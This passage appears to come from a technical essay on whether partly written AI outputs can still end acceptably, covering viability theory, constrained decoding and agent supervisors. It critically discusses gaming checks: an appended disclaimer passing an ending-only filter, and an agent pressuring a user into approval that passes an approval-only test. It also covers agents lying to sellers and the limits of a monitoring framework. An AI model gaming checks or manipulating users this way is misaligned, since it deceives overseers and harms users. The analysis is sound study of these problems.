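| Samples up to 20 candidates per step, with a perfect checker | at most 60 | 68% |

If three steps remain and each sampled step is right with probability 0.1, one continuation succeeds with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, and at least one of twenty succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. With a checker at each step, the decoder finds the right step among twenty candidates with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and completes all three steps with probability of about 68%. Sampling complete continuations would take about 1,130 attempts, or 3,400 steps, to match this.

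The prefix and the model are the same in all four rows, so recoverability depends on the decoder as well as the state. An engineer who calls a half-written answer recoverable should say which decoder, how many samples and what kind of checker the claim assumes.

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an idealised checker, called a *process verifier*, that accepts a prefix if and only if some acceptable completion exists. In the paper's simplest case, only one string of D binary digits is acceptable, and the model picks each digit at random. On average, finding that string takes 2ᴰ·D calls to the model if the verifier checks only complete strings, and 2D calls if it checks the prefix after every digit. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

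Small errors in the checker can greatly reduce the chance of success. If it also accepts one wrong step in twenty, and the decoder takes the first candidate accepted, the chance of getting through the three steps falls from 68% to about 29%.

The number of attempts can even change which of two models looks more capable. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared a small model with a version of it given further reinforcement learning. On leg-counting puzzles, the trained version solved 28% in one attempt and the original solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle, the trained version solved 30% and the original solved 40%.

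### When almost everything is possible

If we called a prefix recoverable whenever the model could continue it acceptably, without specifying a decoder, the answer would usually be the same for the best model and for one with random weights. Language models normally turn their scores into probabilities with softmax, a function that gives every token a probability above zero. As Wu and colleagues note, every finite completion that the generation rules allow then has a positive probability too. Whether the model *could* continue acceptably therefore depends only on whether any acceptable text begins with the prefix.

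If a prefix only needs to have some possible acceptable ending, a few prefixes still fail, such as "Alfred" when the user wants Darwin's name and nothing else. Most pass, because a long enough continuation can usually correct earlier mistakes.

Many decoders discard unlikely tokens, which limits the continuations they can produce. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes one, sparsemax, that gives low-scoring tokens a probability of exactly zero. If the only acceptable continuation begins with such a token, the prefix is recoverable under plain sampling but not under sparsemax. The practical difference may be tiny, since the probability of recovery under plain sampling could be one in a billion.

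A threshold avoids both problems. Wu and colleagues call a question accessible to a model if the model's chance of answering it correctly under a stated decoding procedure exceeds a chosen ε. The same definition works for prefixes and separates a one-in-ten chance from a one-in-a-billion chance.

### Small risks over a long run

Long tasks cause the opposite problem. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 0.001 probability of making a mistake it can't undo. It avoids such a mistake for 1,000 steps with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Only about one run in 22,000 gets through 10,000 steps without one, and the probability of avoiding one forever is zero. If no policy can lower the risk, the set of states that are safe forever is empty at every positive confidence level, even though the risk at each step is small.

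Doyen and De Lara give an example in which even the best policy sometimes faces a 1% risk, and they report 67% survival over 40 steps. (That is the figure for running the risk at every step. Under the rules they state, the system is exposed only about every other step, and survival works out nearer 82%.)

The definition becomes useful again once we state a horizon and a probability. At a risk of 0.001 per step, the agent meets a 90% threshold for 105 steps but not for 106. If a task ends, its end is the natural horizon. The car, for example, is in no more danger once it has stopped. An agent could also survive forever if the risk shrank fast enough. If the risk started at 0.001 per step and halved after every 1,000 steps, about 13.5% of runs would never fail.

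### Recoverable but not recognised

An agent may be in a recoverable state without any way to know it. The robot with one altitude reading can't tell because it lacks information about the world. In the three-step example, successful continuations are rarely sampled. Someone who tried twenty complete continuations would see only failures 98% of the time, and might well conclude that the prefix was a dead end.

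Sometimes the obstacle is computation. Botta and colleagues construct a task in which every string has a positive probability and a finished string is easy to check, but finding an acceptable one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. The task is a version of the knapsack problem, like choosing items whose prices add up to an exact total. Fast methods exist when the numbers are small. A perfect process verifier would make the search easy, so for such tasks the verifier must also be hard to compute.

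A system that can't tell whether a state is recoverable still has to carry on or stop. The Agent Viability Framework, the scheme for supervising agents that Marín and Chaudhary based on Aubin's work, comes down on the side of caution. It permits an action x only if

S(x) ≥ B̂(x) + ε

where S(x) is the agent's observed capacity to act correctly, B̂(x) is an estimated bound on the risk that the supervisor can't observe, and ε is a safety margin. The bound has three parts, for drift in the agent's behaviour, for unequal treatment of different groups, and for sequences of actions that are harmful only in combination.

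The rule is sensible if its premises hold, but those premises are strong. Marín and Chaudhary call the rule a design principle, not a theorem, and they conjecture that the three parts cover the known failures of deployed agents. The bound comes from finite samples, so the true risk can exceed it. "Capacity" is mainly an estimate of how well the action fits the agent's normal behaviour. An entirely normal action, such as removing a fourth cheap item from the cart, can still use up the last chance to finish.

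Their theorem that the framework's viability kernel is never empty is also weaker than it sounds, because the proof allows the supervisor to stop the agent at any time and counts a stopped agent as viable. Stopping the agent steering a car towards an obstacle wouldn't stop the car. They hypothesize that an agent can stay within its limits while it keeps working, but leave testing this for later.

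The framework also forecasts when an agent will cross a limit, by averaging three safety margins and extending the recent trend in a straight line. In one worked example, an agent that screens loan applications blocks a growing share of those from a minority group. The forecast gives it 1,219 more operations because two healthy margins raise the average, but the fairness margin alone would run out after about 181. Marín and Chaudhary call the forecast conservative, but it is an upper bound on the time left, so when it is wrong, it warns too late. In the example, a separate check on the disparity catches the problem. The forecast also assumes that the agent keeps its current policy, so it can't show whether a better policy could still recover.

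All these figures come from equations with assumed inputs. Marín and Chaudhary report no measured detection rates, false-alarm rates or delays, and no comparison with simpler supervisors. So far, the framework is a proposal for what to monitor, with no evidence that it catches failing agents in time.

### Counting the good continuations

Two states can have the same chance of success but offer different numbers of ways to succeed. If a website goes down, an agent with four good routes can switch to another, while an agent with only one may fail. *Viability of Future Actions* measures a state's robustness by the number of viable actions in it. By this measure, the car at (10, 4), where the driver can brake or coast, is more robust than the car at (6, 4), where only braking works. In the paper's experiments, agents learned to cross a grid beside a cliff, with a bonus for keeping their choices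 random. As the bonus grew, they came to prefer longer routes farther from the edge.

For text, counting single tokens would be misleading, since many different wordings express the same solution. Zhang (2026), in *Mirror Horizon*, groups successful continuations by method and defines *viable continuation capacity* as

(probability of success) × (effective number of distinct successful methods)

The effective number of methods is the exponential of their entropy, so four equally common methods count as four, but if one of the four dominates, they count as little more than one.

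Zhang tried the measure on 30 school mathematics problems, with 32 sampled solutions for each. A model with 3 billion parameters got 23% of its samples right and one with 0.5 billion got 10%, but the smaller model solved slightly more of the problems at least once (67% against 63%). The pilot is small, and Zhang sorted methods by features such as length and arithmetic signs, so he may have counted differences in style as differences in method.

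The product can also hide a poor chance of success. A state from which an agent succeeds half the time, by four equally common methods, has a capacity of 2, while one from which it succeeds 95% of the time by a single method has a capacity of 0.95. The second state is better for an agent with only one attempt.

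## Which continuations count as acceptable

Viability theory takes the constraint set and the target as given, but for text and software agents, choosing them is much of the difficulty.

Researchers don't even use the word "safe" consistently. According to *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some papers call a state safe if it isn't yet a failure, and others only if failure is still avoidable. A robot that has stumbled beyond recovery but hasn't hit the ground is safe by the looser definition only. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) takes the stricter view and describes the viability kernel as the largest safe set. For an unfinished output, which also has to end well, the strict view becomes the thesis that a state is safe if and only if an acceptable continuation exists from it. The thesis rests on four premises:

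- Harm depends on the whole trajectory.
- The prefix has done no harm yet.
- Later steps can repair earlier ones.
- Someone can say which endings are acceptable.

A standard for whole trajectories can also forbid single steps, which answers the objection that some steps are wrong however things turn out. If a shopping agent lies to a seller to get a discount, for example, the lie is wrong even if the order comes in under $50. To rule it out, an engineer can add to the state a record of whether the agent has lied, then remove from the constraint set every state in which it has. But the thesis doesn't define what is harmful. The people who draw up the constraint set have to decide that, and the mathematics is only a way to work out the consequences.

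### "Ignore the above"

If a checker looks only at how a text ends, every prefix is recoverable, because the model can always add a disclaimer. For example, a model that has written working instructions for stealing a car can add "Ignore the above, I can't help with that", and the output passes. A filter based on recoverability would therefore never intervene.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a requirement as a set of complete runs of a program. A requirement has *uniform liveness* if the same continuation satisfies it when added to any partial run. A test that depends only on the ending has this property, so every prefix can still be completed acceptably.

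The remedy is to judge the whole text, including what readers could do with it. The car thief still has the instructions after reading the disclaimer. A correction can repair a false statement, because a reader who believes the correction stops relying on the statement, but it can't repair a disclosure, such as a stranger's home address, because readers can still use the information.

Judging the whole text can also be too strict. If any wrong sentence makes an output permanently unacceptable, a calculation that contains a slip and corrects it two lines later counts as a failure. A workable test has to accept some repairs and reject others, which requires some idea of how people will read the text.

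### A draft and a delivered message

Suppose a patient asks how many tablets to take. The right answer is one, but the model writes "Take four tablets now" and, a few sentences later, "Correction: take only one". If the program holds the text back until it is complete, it can delete the wrong dose before the patient sees it. If it streams each word to the patient's phone, the patient may have swallowed four tablets before the correction appears.

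The streamed dose is a commitment, like the message about the refund. So the premise that the prefix has not yet done harm is true for a private draft but may be false for delivered text.

Even a quick correction helps only if the reader acts on it. Pandya and colleagues tested a guardrail that wrote advice in full sentences to a simulated driver, played by a language model. They gave the guardrail the correct steering action in advance, so it only had to persuade the driver to take it. The driver reached the goal safely in 85% of runs, but in 53% when told to heed only advice that seemed particularly urgent. A mild correction after a confidently stated wrong dose might fail in the same way.

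### Stopping has consequences too

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, like Marín and Chaudhary's framework, treats stopping as always available and safe. The permitted actions always include HALT, which hands control to a human and counts as a safe ending. On that assumption, every state that isn't already a failure has an acceptable continuation.

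In a chat, it is usually reasonable to count a refusal as an acceptable ending, because it leaves most users roughly where they were, though not someone who has asked how to help a choking child. If an agent has debited one account and not yet credited the other, stopping leaves the money missing. Stopping an agent that is driving a car may cause a crash.

Pandya and colleagues' driving experiments show how letting an agent stop without penalty can distort a test. They compared their guardrail with one that simply stopped the agent when it detected danger. The stopping guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation before the crash. It brought no more cars safely to the goal than the unprotected models did. A fair test would keep the simulation running after the guardrail stops the agent and record what happens to the car.

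### Avoiding harm and finishing the job

A harmless refusal may still leave the job undone. Computer scientists distinguish *safety* properties, which forbid something bad, from *liveness* properties, which require something good to happen eventually. "Never place an order over $50" is a safety property, and "eventually place an order" is a liveness property. Under Alpern and Schneider's definitions, a run that violates a safety property has an identifiable point after which no continuation can satisfy it, whereas any partial run can still be continued so that it satisfies a given liveness property. They prove that every requirement on runs combines a safety property and a liveness property.

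A system can satisfy many safety properties by doing nothing. In *Session 9 Liveness*, Leslie Lamport gives the example of a rule that two processes must never be in a critical section of their code at the same time. An algorithm that never lets any process in obeys this rule.

Liveness is harder to monitor, because an agent that hasn't checked out yet might still do so tomorrow. But requirements with a finite time limit are safety properties, as the newsletter Computer Things points out. If the requirement is "check out within an hour", a monitor can detect a violation as soon as the hour passes without a checkout.

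A dead end like the $66 cart involves both safety and liveness. *Preserving Liveness* (Abadi, Alpern and colleagues, 1991) discusses specifications that are *machine closed*, meaning that the liveness requirement doesn't rule out any finite behaviour that the safety requirement allows. The shopping task isn't machine closed, because the requirement to finish implicitly forbids removing a fourth cheap item, even though removing it breaks no safety rule.

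Machine closure stops a program from "painting itself into a corner", a phrase Abadi and colleagues quote from earlier work. But they argue that requiring it everywhere is neither possible nor desirable, partly because some goals are simplest to state without it. An earlier result by Abadi and Lamport requires it only of the lower-level implementation. The same arrangement would suit an AI agent, with the user stating the goal simply and the software working out the stricter rule, "stay in the capture basin", under which every permitted prefix can still lead to a good ending.

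### When nothing acceptable is left

The toy car at distance 5 and speed 4 is bound to crash, but it hits the wall at speed 1 if the driver brakes at every step and at speed 4 if the driver coasts. Both paths leave the constraint set, so membership in the kernel gives no reason to brake. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021), which models a lake and a neighbouring farm, concludes that outside the kernel one has to study resilience or redefine the problem.

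Either way, someone has to add a measure of damage. One such measure is the *time of crisis*, which *Scale of viability and minimal time of crisis* (1998) defines as the least time that any path from a given state spends outside the constraint set. Bayen and Pfeiffer (2019), in *Second-order analysis for the time crisis problem*, write it as the minimum, over all policies, of

∫₀ᵀ 1[x(t) ∉ K] dt

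where the bracket counts 1 while the state is outside K and 0 otherwise.

An alternative is to return to the viability kernel as fast as possible. *Minimal time crisis versus minimum time to reach a viability kernel* compares the two aims, which can conflict, in a model of predators and prey. Suppose a website is down. A full repair would keep it down for three hours. A quick patch would restore it after one hour and hold for three. The site would then go down for another hour while engineers finished the repair. The patch cuts the downtime from three hours to two, but delays the permanent fix from three hours to five.

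Both measures track time, not severity. The safety value function grades severity in the same units as the margin. In the shop, a cart whose total can still be reduced to $54 has a value of −4, and one stuck at $60 has a value of −10. But if a car must hit either a hedge or a pedestrian, a margin based on distance to the nearest obstacle doesn't help in choosing between them.

### Survival first, or one scale

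A measure of damage doesn't determine how much risk of failure to accept for a better result. Kirk (2026), in *Continuation—Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, argues that the risk of failure and the quality of the result shouldn't be put on one scale when failure ends the game.

Suppose an agent runs a small business. A cautious plan has a 99% chance of keeping it solvent, in which case it earns $100,000. A bold plan has a 90% chance of keeping it solvent and earning $120,000. If bankruptcy counts as zero, the bold plan has the higher expected value, $108,000 against $99,000. If bankruptcy counts as a loss of $200,000, the cautious plan has the higher expected value, $97,000 against $88,000. Kirk argues that the game doesn't supply a value for bankruptcy, because payoffs after bankruptcy would describe a business that no longer exists. *Continuation-performance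 decomposition* avoids the need for this value by first comparing the plans' chances of surviving to each successive horizon, which puts the cautious plan ahead. It compares average payoffs among the surviving runs only if those chances are equal.

Kirk presents the rule as a consequence of three conditions on how to rank plans, not as a preference for caution. The most important is that the ranking must not depend on payoffs assigned to failed runs. But the proof is only a sketch, and the conditions don't require survival to come first. For example, a score could multiply a plan's chance of survival by its average payoff when it survives. This score ignores payoffs on failed runs and agrees with Kirk's rule when survival chances are equal, yet it ranks the bold plan higher. It does break the remaining condition as Kirk writes it. But that condition itself conflicts with putting survival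 first, because it makes two plans equally good whenever their surviving runs look alike, even if one survives 99% of the time and the other 1%.

Comparing horizons in order also gives odd results. If one plan has a 1% risk of failure at the first step and none afterwards, and another has no risk at the first step and a 50% risk at the second, Kirk's rule ranks the second plan higher because it is less likely to have failed by the first horizon. Kirk also claims that the rule matches ordinary evaluation as the penalty for failure grows without limit, but in this example the penalty Kirk defines would favour the first plan. A more general version of the theory allows other measures of survival, and using the probability of surviving forever would reverse the ranking.

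Putting survival first is easier to defend as a preference. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, trace the single scale of standard decision theory to an axiom called continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be as good as B. Someone who thinks any chance of a catastrophe is worse than every safe option violates this axiom. Representing such preferences takes two numbers. Options are compared first on the probability of safety, and ties are broken by the expected value given safety. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals that can't be traded off may be less common in practice.

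A strong form of the opposing view is the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that maximizing a single number can express any goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that this excludes goals with no common measure. The best argument for a common measure is that almost every action carries some risk. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers how someone who gives one consideration absolute priority could handle a small probability of violating it. If any probability above zero is too much, the rule forbids nearly everything, and a car that puts survival first could never drive. If only a certain violation counts, the priority almost never applies.

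An intermediate risk threshold leads to a paradox. Suppose an agent may take any worthwhile action with a risk below 1%. Two tasks with independent risks of 0.9% are each permissible, but doing both is not, because the combined risk is about 1.8%.

Governments already measure deaths and money on one scale. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values preventing one death at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as the base year. At that value, a road barrier whose only benefit is preventing one expected death is worth building for $10 million but not for $20 million.

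*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) replies that theories with absolute priorities can still give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. For an AI agent, setting one risk limit for the whole task seems more sensible than giving survival strict priority. Two risks of 0.9% would count toward the same limit, and a tiny gain in safety wouldn't outweigh everything else. Someone would still have to choose the limit and decide what counts as one task, and doing so means trading safety against usefulness.

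### Standards that people dispute or change

Sometimes several people have a say in which endings are acceptable, and they disagree. Suppose a half-written report has used 400 words to answer five of eight objections, at 80 words each. One manager wants at most 500 words, and another wants all eight objections answered at the same level of detail, which would take 640. The report can still be finished in a way that satisfies one manager or the other, but not both. The same conflict arises in the lake model, where from some states every path ends with either a lake overloaded with nutrients or farming that can't continue. Pandya and colleagues trained each guardrail for one fixed standard and left differing stakeholder needs to future work.

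A standard can also change during the task. Aubin (1987), in *Viability Tubes and the Target Problem*, used "tubes", constraint sets that vary with time, to connect a starting set to a target. An agent that knows the schedule of changes can plan for them. An unexpected change can create a dead end even if the agent does nothing. If the user cuts the shopping budget to $45 after the agent has removed three cheap items, no further step can make the cart acceptable, though it could have met the old budget.

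An agent can also sometimes recover from a dead end by changing the standard instead of the cart. It could fairly ask the user for the extra four dollars that would save the $66 cart. Pestering the user into accepting a bad order would be unfair, but it would pass a test that checks only whether the user approved in the end. That test has the same flaw as the checker that reads only the last line. A better standard would also cover how the agent obtained the approval.

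## Programs and data formats: deciding whether a prefix can be completed

A published grammar defines exactly which files are valid JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, so people can't argue over validity as they can over whether a report is finished. A computer can check a complete file almost instantly. The standard can be just as exact for code that has to compile, or for the order in which an agent may use its tools. When it is, software can sometimes decide for certain whether an unfinished output still has an acceptable ending.

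A prefix is *completable*, or *viable*, if some continuation turns it into an acceptable output. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2027), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, define this for a prefix w and a set L of acceptable outputs:

w is viable if wu is in L for some sequence of tokens u

The completable prefixes are the capture basin of the finished, valid outputs. The text `{"city": "Par` is completable, because the model can still finish the word and close the quotation marks and the brace. The text `{city:` isn't, because JSON requires quotation marks around names and later tokens can't insert them.

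### Masking the tokens that lead nowhere

*Constrained decoding* applies this test while the model is writing. Each new token takes four steps:

1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. A *checker* works out which tokens would leave the prefix completable.
3. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called *masking*.
4. The decoder scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1, then picks a token.

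Suppose the text so far is `{"days":3` and the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to a comma, 0.3 to a closing brace and 0.2 to the word "days". Only the comma and the brace can lead to valid JSON, so masking removes "days", and the other two probabilities are rescaled to 0.625 and 0.375. The checker allows the end-of-output token only when the text is already complete.

A checker is *sound* if every token it allows keeps a completable prefix completable, and *complete* if it allows every such token. For example, the output might have to be a string of balanced brackets with at most six symbols. The prefix `(((` can be completed as `((()))`, but `((((` cannot be completed because it needs four closing brackets, for a total of eight symbols. A checker that enforces balance but ignores the limit is complete, because it allows every token that keeps the prefix completable, but it is unsound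 because it also allows `((((`. A checker that enforces both balance and the limit but never allows more than two unclosed brackets is sound but incomplete, because it prevents the decoder from writing `((()))`.

An exact checker for this task only has to track how many symbols a prefix has used and how many brackets are still open. Sixteen combinations of these counts can arise before the limit runs out. Working backwards from the finished strings, as in the capture-basin recursion, shows that ten of them are completable, namely those with no more open brackets than symbols left.

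### A proof that the mask is right

Real formats are harder, partly because tokens don't line up with the units of a grammar. One token may hold two JSON symbols, such as `}]`, while another holds only part of one, such as the "tru" of "true". A vocabulary also has tens of thousands of tokens, so testing each from scratch would take seconds per step. Engineers therefore use shortcuts, which can introduce bugs. Bhat and colleagues report that earlier tests found published decoders that produced ungrammatical output, blocked valid tokens, or never finished preparing for simple grammars.

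Bhat and colleagues used Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, to prove that a checker called GreatGramma is sound and complete. After any completable prefix, the checker allows a token exactly when the text with that token added can still be completed into a grammatical output. It allows the end token exactly when the text is already grammatical. To their knowledge, this is the first machine-checked proof for a whole constrained-decoding algorithm.

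Writing the proof exposed a bug in the published design. For the pattern `(ab)*a`, which matches "a", "aba", "ababa" and so on, the design could let the output stop after "ab". It used the same internal state for "nothing read yet", where stopping was allowed, and "halfway through the pattern", where it wasn't.

The theorem assumes that every individual character is available as a token, that the component that splits text into units does not recognize an empty unit, and that neither this component nor the parser has dead ends among its internal states. Removing the dead ends in advance amounts to computing a capture basin once, so during decoding the checker only has to test whether a next state exists.

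The most restrictive assumption is that whitespace can separate any two units without changing the meaning. Bhat and colleagues proved that a small JSON-like language meets this condition, but Python and YAML, where indentation carries meaning, may not. The theorem also allows a continuation of any length, so if a service cuts off every output after a fixed number of tokens, a checker that is exact in this sense can still accept a prefix like `((((` when too few tokens remain to close it.

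### Valid outputs in the wrong proportions

Even a perfect mask can distort what a model writes. Suppose the next token must be A or B, and both are completable.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given by the model | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the model would then end acceptably | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Product of the two | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Share of the model's acceptable outputs | 9% | 91% |
| Share of outputs under masking | 90% | 10% |

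If we sampled from the unmasked model and discarded the failures, about 91% of the remaining outputs would begin with B. With masking, the model picks A 90% of the time, because a valid output can still begin with A, and is then forced onto a path it would have followed only once in a hundred attempts.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with five-digit binary strings. The grammar accepts 00000 and all 16 strings that begin with 1. A model that chooses every digit at random should produce each of these 17 strings equally often. But a masked decoder picks 0 as the first digit half the time and must then write four more zeros, so half the outputs are 00000 instead of one in 17.

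*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that the same distortion affects a common way of speeding up generation, in which a larger model checks proposed tokens. It argues that users of such systems implicitly trust that a valid output also reflects the model's probabilities.

*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example of this distortion. When asked for a sentence ending in "in the park", a masking tool produced a garbled phrase about a silhouette and something "heavily secured", with "in the park" tacked on the end. The paper's method, Ctrl-G, wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

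### Weighting tokens by their chance of success

To get the right proportions, the decoder should multiply each token's probability by the chance that the finished output will be acceptable:

P(next token | prefix, success) ∝ P(next token | prefix) × P(success | prefix + next token)

This is Bayes' rule, and in the example it gives B a probability of about 91%. The second factor is the model's chance of success when it samples normally from that point, so it measures recoverability under the policy being run. Replacing every positive chance of success with 1 reduces the rule to masking.

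That chance is hard to compute because it is a sum over all acceptable continuations, and there are usually too many to list. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* gives exact corrections for some simple classes of grammar, including balanced brackets. Ctrl-G instead approximates the language model with a much simpler one for which the sum is manageable.

The simpler model is a *hidden Markov model*. It moves at random among a fixed number of hidden states and emits a token from each, with probabilities that depend only on the current hidden state. Zhang and colleagues train it on text sampled from the language model. They express the constraint as a *finite automaton*, a machine that reads one token at a time and ends in an accepting state if the text is acceptable. For the rule "the phrase 'gets cold' must appear", the automaton needs three states: no match in progress, just read "gets",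 and phrase found.

Once we know the hidden state z, the automaton state s and the number of tokens left k, nothing else about the prefix matters to the hidden Markov model's prediction. Ctrl-G can therefore fill in a table of success chances by working backwards from the end:

F₀(z, s) = 1 if s is accepting, and 0 otherwise

Fₖ(z, s) = the sum, over each next hidden state z′ and token x, of P(z′ | z) × P(x | z′) × Fₖ₋₁(z′, s′)

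where s′ is the automaton's state after it reads x. Suppose there is only one hidden state, and "gets" and "cold" each have probability 0.1. If the text has just reached "gets" and two tokens remain, the phrase appears at once with probability 0.1. With probability 0.1 × 0.1, the model instead writes "gets" again and then "cold". The total is 0.11. Starting from nothing useful, the chance is only 0.01.

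The program can't observe the hidden state, so it computes the probability of each possible state given the prefix and averages over them. For n tokens, m automaton transitions and h hidden states, the amount of computation grows in proportion to nmh².

On CommonGen, a test that asks for a sentence containing given words, Ctrl-G with GPT-2 Large met the constraint every time. FUDGE, an earlier method that estimates future success with a trained classifier, met it 47% of the time. Ctrl-G's guarantee doesn't depend on how well the hidden Markov model imitates the language model, as Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Meta-Ctrl*. If no acceptable continuation exists after a token, the estimated chance of success is exactly zero, so the decoder never picks that token. Errors in the approximation affect only the choice among the remaining tokens.

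Those errors can still be large. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, compared predictions after "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one". An ordinary hidden Markov model gave almost the same next words for both, though "season" and "game" are much more likely for a coach. They therefore estimated the hidden state from the language model's internal representation of the prefix and left the calculation about the future unchanged. This reduced next-token perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 60%, and decoding took 14% longer.

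Meta-Ctrl extends the method to robot plans, where an action can be correctly written but impossible, such as putting a plate in a closed dishwasher. A single automaton covering both the wording and the state of the room would need 107 terabytes of memory for a typical task. Meta-Ctrl uses separate automata for tokens and actions, which need less than 2 gigabytes.

In a test of 100 household tasks, Llama 3.1 8B achieved none of the goals on its own, and enforcing the format alone didn't help. Enforcing rules about actions as well let all its plans run to completion, and 47 achieved their goals. A separate paper, *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026), uses Ctrl-G's estimate to impose a chosen structure on a model's reasoning.

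### Checking the space of possible programs

A grammar can't express everything that makes a program acceptable. The prefix `1 + myString` can still become a well-typed program, even though it seems to add text to a number, because the next characters may be `.length`. A checker therefore has to consider the programs that the prefix could become.

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a *realizability* problem, which means deciding whether a given set of programs contains one that meets the requirement. Suppose the task is to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and the model has written `1+2`. ChopChop blocks another plus sign because it would make 2, an even number, part of the sum. It allows another 2 because `1+22` can still become `1+221`, which is a valid answer.

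To reach this verdict, ChopChop first lists the ways to read the last symbol. The 2 may be a complete number or the start of a longer one. It then builds a finite description of every program that could follow, using loops to represent infinite sets, much as "a sum is a number, or a sum plus a number" describes infinitely many sums. User-supplied functions remove programs that contain even numbers or have an odd total. If any programs remain, the prefix can be completed.

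For TypeScript, the checker removes many badly typed programs but keeps some it can't rule out. It is complete but not sound, and Nagy and colleagues note that no checker could be both for this problem. An unsound checker can let the decoder reach a prefix that has no valid completion, but ChopChop still never returns an invalid program if it can check the finished program correctly.

Nagy and colleagues tested three small models at five levels of randomness. In one test, the models had to rewrite ten short programs without changing what they computed. In the other, they wrote TypeScript for 72 tasks. The table shows successful runs.

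| Test and model | No constraint | Grammar only | ChopChop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B (50 runs) | 0 | 1 | 45 |
| Rewriting, CodeLlama-7B (50) | 13 | 23 | 41 |
| Rewriting, CodeLlama-13B (50) | 13 | 15 | 38 |
| TypeScript, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B (360) | 214 | 126 | 274 |
| TypeScript, CodeLlama-7B (360) | 308 | 289 | 339 |
| TypeScript, CodeLlama-13B (360) | 259 | 236 | 319 |

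In the TypeScript test, a program counted as a success if it compiled, whether or not it solved the task. Using the grammar alone did worse than using no constraint, probably because the grammar covered only part of the language and blocked some programs that would have compiled. An earlier tool built for TypeScript covers more of the language and beat ChopChop with all three models. In the rewriting test, the grammar was loose enough that CodeLlama-7B could write "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program", which parsed as a series of function calls.

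The failures show that a particular model may be unable to finish a prefix even when a valid completion exists. In one program generated with only the grammar enforced, CodeLlama-7B declared a value as constant and later tried to change it. ChopChop would allow the declaration, since a valid program could still follow, and block the later change. A valid completion would still exist at that point, but the model would already be following an approach that needs the change. Nagy and colleagues report that models in this position usually can't recover. At best they produce valid but useless text, such as whitespace and comments, and at worst they nest arithmetic expressions ever deeper until the checker times out.

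### Permitted sequences of tool calls

The same test can apply to an agent's actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent that must confirm a user's identity before it looks at an order. In one test, a user asked to return a camera, and the agent disclosed the order details without confirming who the user was, despite a guardrail based on a second language model.

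Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, lets developers write such rules in a formal language. Before the agent makes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and uses a *solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying logical formulas, to check whether some sequence of later calls would satisfy every rule. If none would, the agent has to generate a different call. Under the rule "after opening a file, close it", opening a file is allowed because the agent can still close it. But if the agent tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C records an error instead of a safe ending.

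Kamath and colleagues proved that every call Agent-C allows leaves the rules satisfiable, and that every run with a safe ending obeys them. They also measured how often agents followed the rules and how often they completed customer-service tasks while doing so.

| Agent | Followed policies | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 77.4% | 71.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 75.2% |
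| GPT-5 alone | 83.7% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 70.6% |

The 100% compliance scores largely follow from the design, because a call that fails the check never runs. An agent that did nothing would also comply perfectly, so the gains in completed tasks are more informative.

The proof assumes that the formal rules correctly express the policy and that no other process changes the data while Agent-C is checking it. Agent-C's forward-looking test is also optimistic, because the solver can choose favourable results for calls that haven't happened yet. Suppose an agent that opens an account must later file a form, which it can do only after a successful identity check. Agent-C would let it open the account because the check *could* succeed. If the check then fails, the agent can't meet its obligation. Passing the test therefore shows that a good continuation is possible, but it doesn't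 show that recovery is robust in the sense used earlier for disturbances.

### When the test itself is too hard

In the knapsack task described earlier, a finished answer is easy to check but hard to find. The same problem can affect the test for completable prefixes. Suppose a valid output is a logical formula followed by values that make it true, such as

(a or b) and (not a or b); a = false, b = true

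Checking this line is easy. But deciding whether the formula alone is a completable prefix means finding out whether *any* values make it true. If we add "and (not b)" to the formula, none do, so the prefix can't be completed. There are four combinations of values to try with two variables, and about 10³⁰ with 100. Deciding whether any combination works is the satisfiability problem, which is also NP-hard, so deciding whether such prefixes can be completed is NP-hard too.

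The same obstacle applies to language models. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) point out in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that a standard model computes each next-token probability in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the length of the text. The model therefore can't represent text whose next-token probabilities take longer than that to compute. More training removes this limit only if the number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length.

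*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, for some easily computed model and easily checked constraint, no efficient model that writes one token at a time can produce all the acceptable outputs and no others. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved claim that some problems with easily checked answers can't be solved quickly.

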